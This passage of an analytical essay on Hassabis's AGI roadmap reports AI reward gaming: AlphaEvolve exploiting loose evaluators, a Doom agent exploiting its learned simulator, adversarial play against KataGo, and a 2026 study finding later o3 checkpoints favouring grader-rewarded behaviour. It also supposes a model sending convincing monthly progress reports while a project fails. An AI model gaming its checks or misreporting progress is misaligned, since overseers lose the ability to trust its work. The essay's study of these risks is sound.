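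A model can also write a search program when a task needs one, as GPT-6 Astra did for a maze game in ARC-AGI-3. That would make the planner on Hassabis's roadmap one of the foundation model's tools rather than a permanent layer above it. His proposal would then look much like what OpenAI already does, but it would remain unclear whether it works without a way to check the results. The work on Navier–Stokes took 88 hours, the problem stayed the same throughout, and Lean could check whether the answer was right. Running a company for a year takes much longer, the problems change along the way, and there is no equivalent of Lean to check the decisions.

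### Plans that exploit a mistaken world model

A planner chooses the plan with the best predicted result, so it tends to choose plans whose predictions are too optimistic. Suppose that 100 plans all have a true value of zero, and that the world model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will have an estimated value of about 2.5 on average, all of it error. With 10,000 plans, it will be about 3.9. More search therefore widens the gap between predicted and actual results unless the world model also improves.

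In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned imitation of the video game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from ever shooting. It scored 2,086 there but 193 in the real game, slightly less than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers made the imitation less predictable, the trick stopped working. The agent then scored 918 in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game.

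Adding randomness is a useful remedy when the real game is available for comparison, but nobody has a real run of a five-year plan to compare. A foundation model also learns about business or medicine from what people wrote, so its errors may all be biased in the same direction. For instance, writers report successful start-ups more often than failed ones, so a planner that relied on such a model could keep choosing risky plans. The firm could limit the damage by planning a short way ahead, acting, and replanning from what happened, but it would lose some of the advantage of a long plan.

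A planner with perfect rules can still lose if its value network evaluates positions wrongly. In 2022 researchers trained an adversarial program to beat KataGo, an open program built on AlphaZero's methods and far stronger than any human. The adversarial program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it lost easily to amateurs. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones that KataGo evaluated as safe but that could be captured. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games.

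KataGo had played millions of games and could look ahead, yet it missed something a club player would notice. This suggests that AlphaGo's method may not fix the inconsistency Hassabis complains about. The method doesn't specifically search for such weaknesses, because a program that plays against itself meets only the positions it tends to create. Developers would have to look for them deliberately, which is much harder with an assistant that deals with any subject than with a program that plays on a board of 361 points.

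### Rewards that a system can game

Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness because it improves whatever the reward measures, and outside games the reward is usually a stand-in for what people want. Terence Tao, who tested AlphaEvolve on dozens of mathematical problems in 2025, said it was good at finding loopholes in the evaluators. In one case he and his colleagues wanted a shape whose corners were each at equal distances from several others. The evaluator accepted distances that agreed to many decimal places, so AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same spot. The team saw the problem and tightened the check, but a loophole in an evaluator of business strategies would have been harder to find and fix.

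A model that learns to look for loopholes in general is more worrying than one that finds a loophole in a single task. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often did what they had been taught the grader rewarded.

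The design is clever because in ordinary training a good answer usually satisfies both, so nobody can tell which one the model has learned to aim for. But the experiment covers a single run, and the researchers supplied the conflicting beliefs themselves. Because the model had no safety training, the result is better evidence of what reinforcement learning does alone than of how a released product behaves.

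This finding is a concern for the roadmap because long projects would make rewards harder to define. A model that optimizes for its grader's score might submit a convincing progress report every month while the project fails. An outside check such as the proof checker Lean leaves little room for this, but few long projects have one. Developers can vary the graders, inspect the model's reasoning and test whether it behaves differently when given signs that its work won't be scored. These measures make it harder to game the reward, but they don't give the model a reward that matches what people want.

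### Whether the roadmap includes learning after release

AlphaGo itself lacked continual learning, the first of Hassabis's gaps. DeepMind fixed its weights before the match with Lee Sedol, so AlphaGo learned nothing from the five games, while Lee could study his three defeats before he won the fourth game. Reinforcement learning and planning don't by themselves make a system keep learning after release. A system can spend an hour planning how to solve a customer's problem and retain nothing from that work the next day.

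AlphaZero offers part of a solution, which may be why Hassabis named it as a clue. Its training turns slow search into quick judgement. An assistant might likewise spend an hour working out how to reconcile two accounts, confirm that the totals match, and train on the solution so that the next case takes a minute. But AlphaZero could learn from the result of each game, while the assistant would need another reliable sign that it had done well. AlphaZero also learned only one game at a time. It could generate as many new examples as it needed, and forgetting positions that no longer came up didn't matter. A foundation model trained this way on accounting would have to retain its unrelated abilities, such as speaking French.

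AlphaProof has gone further in mathematics. For the hardest problems, it generates millions of variants and trains on them before it returns to the original. This changes its weights long after the main training, and it works because Lean can check every variant. However, each adaptation is for a single problem and takes days of computing, and the system doesn't steadily improve as it proves more theorems this way.

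DeepMind uses the experience SIMA 2 collects across many tasks to train a later version, so an agent in the middle of a game gains nothing from it. DeepMind lists very long tasks and a short memory of recent events among the agent's remaining weaknesses. The memory is short partly because SIMA 2 has to react quickly, and a longer context would slow it down.
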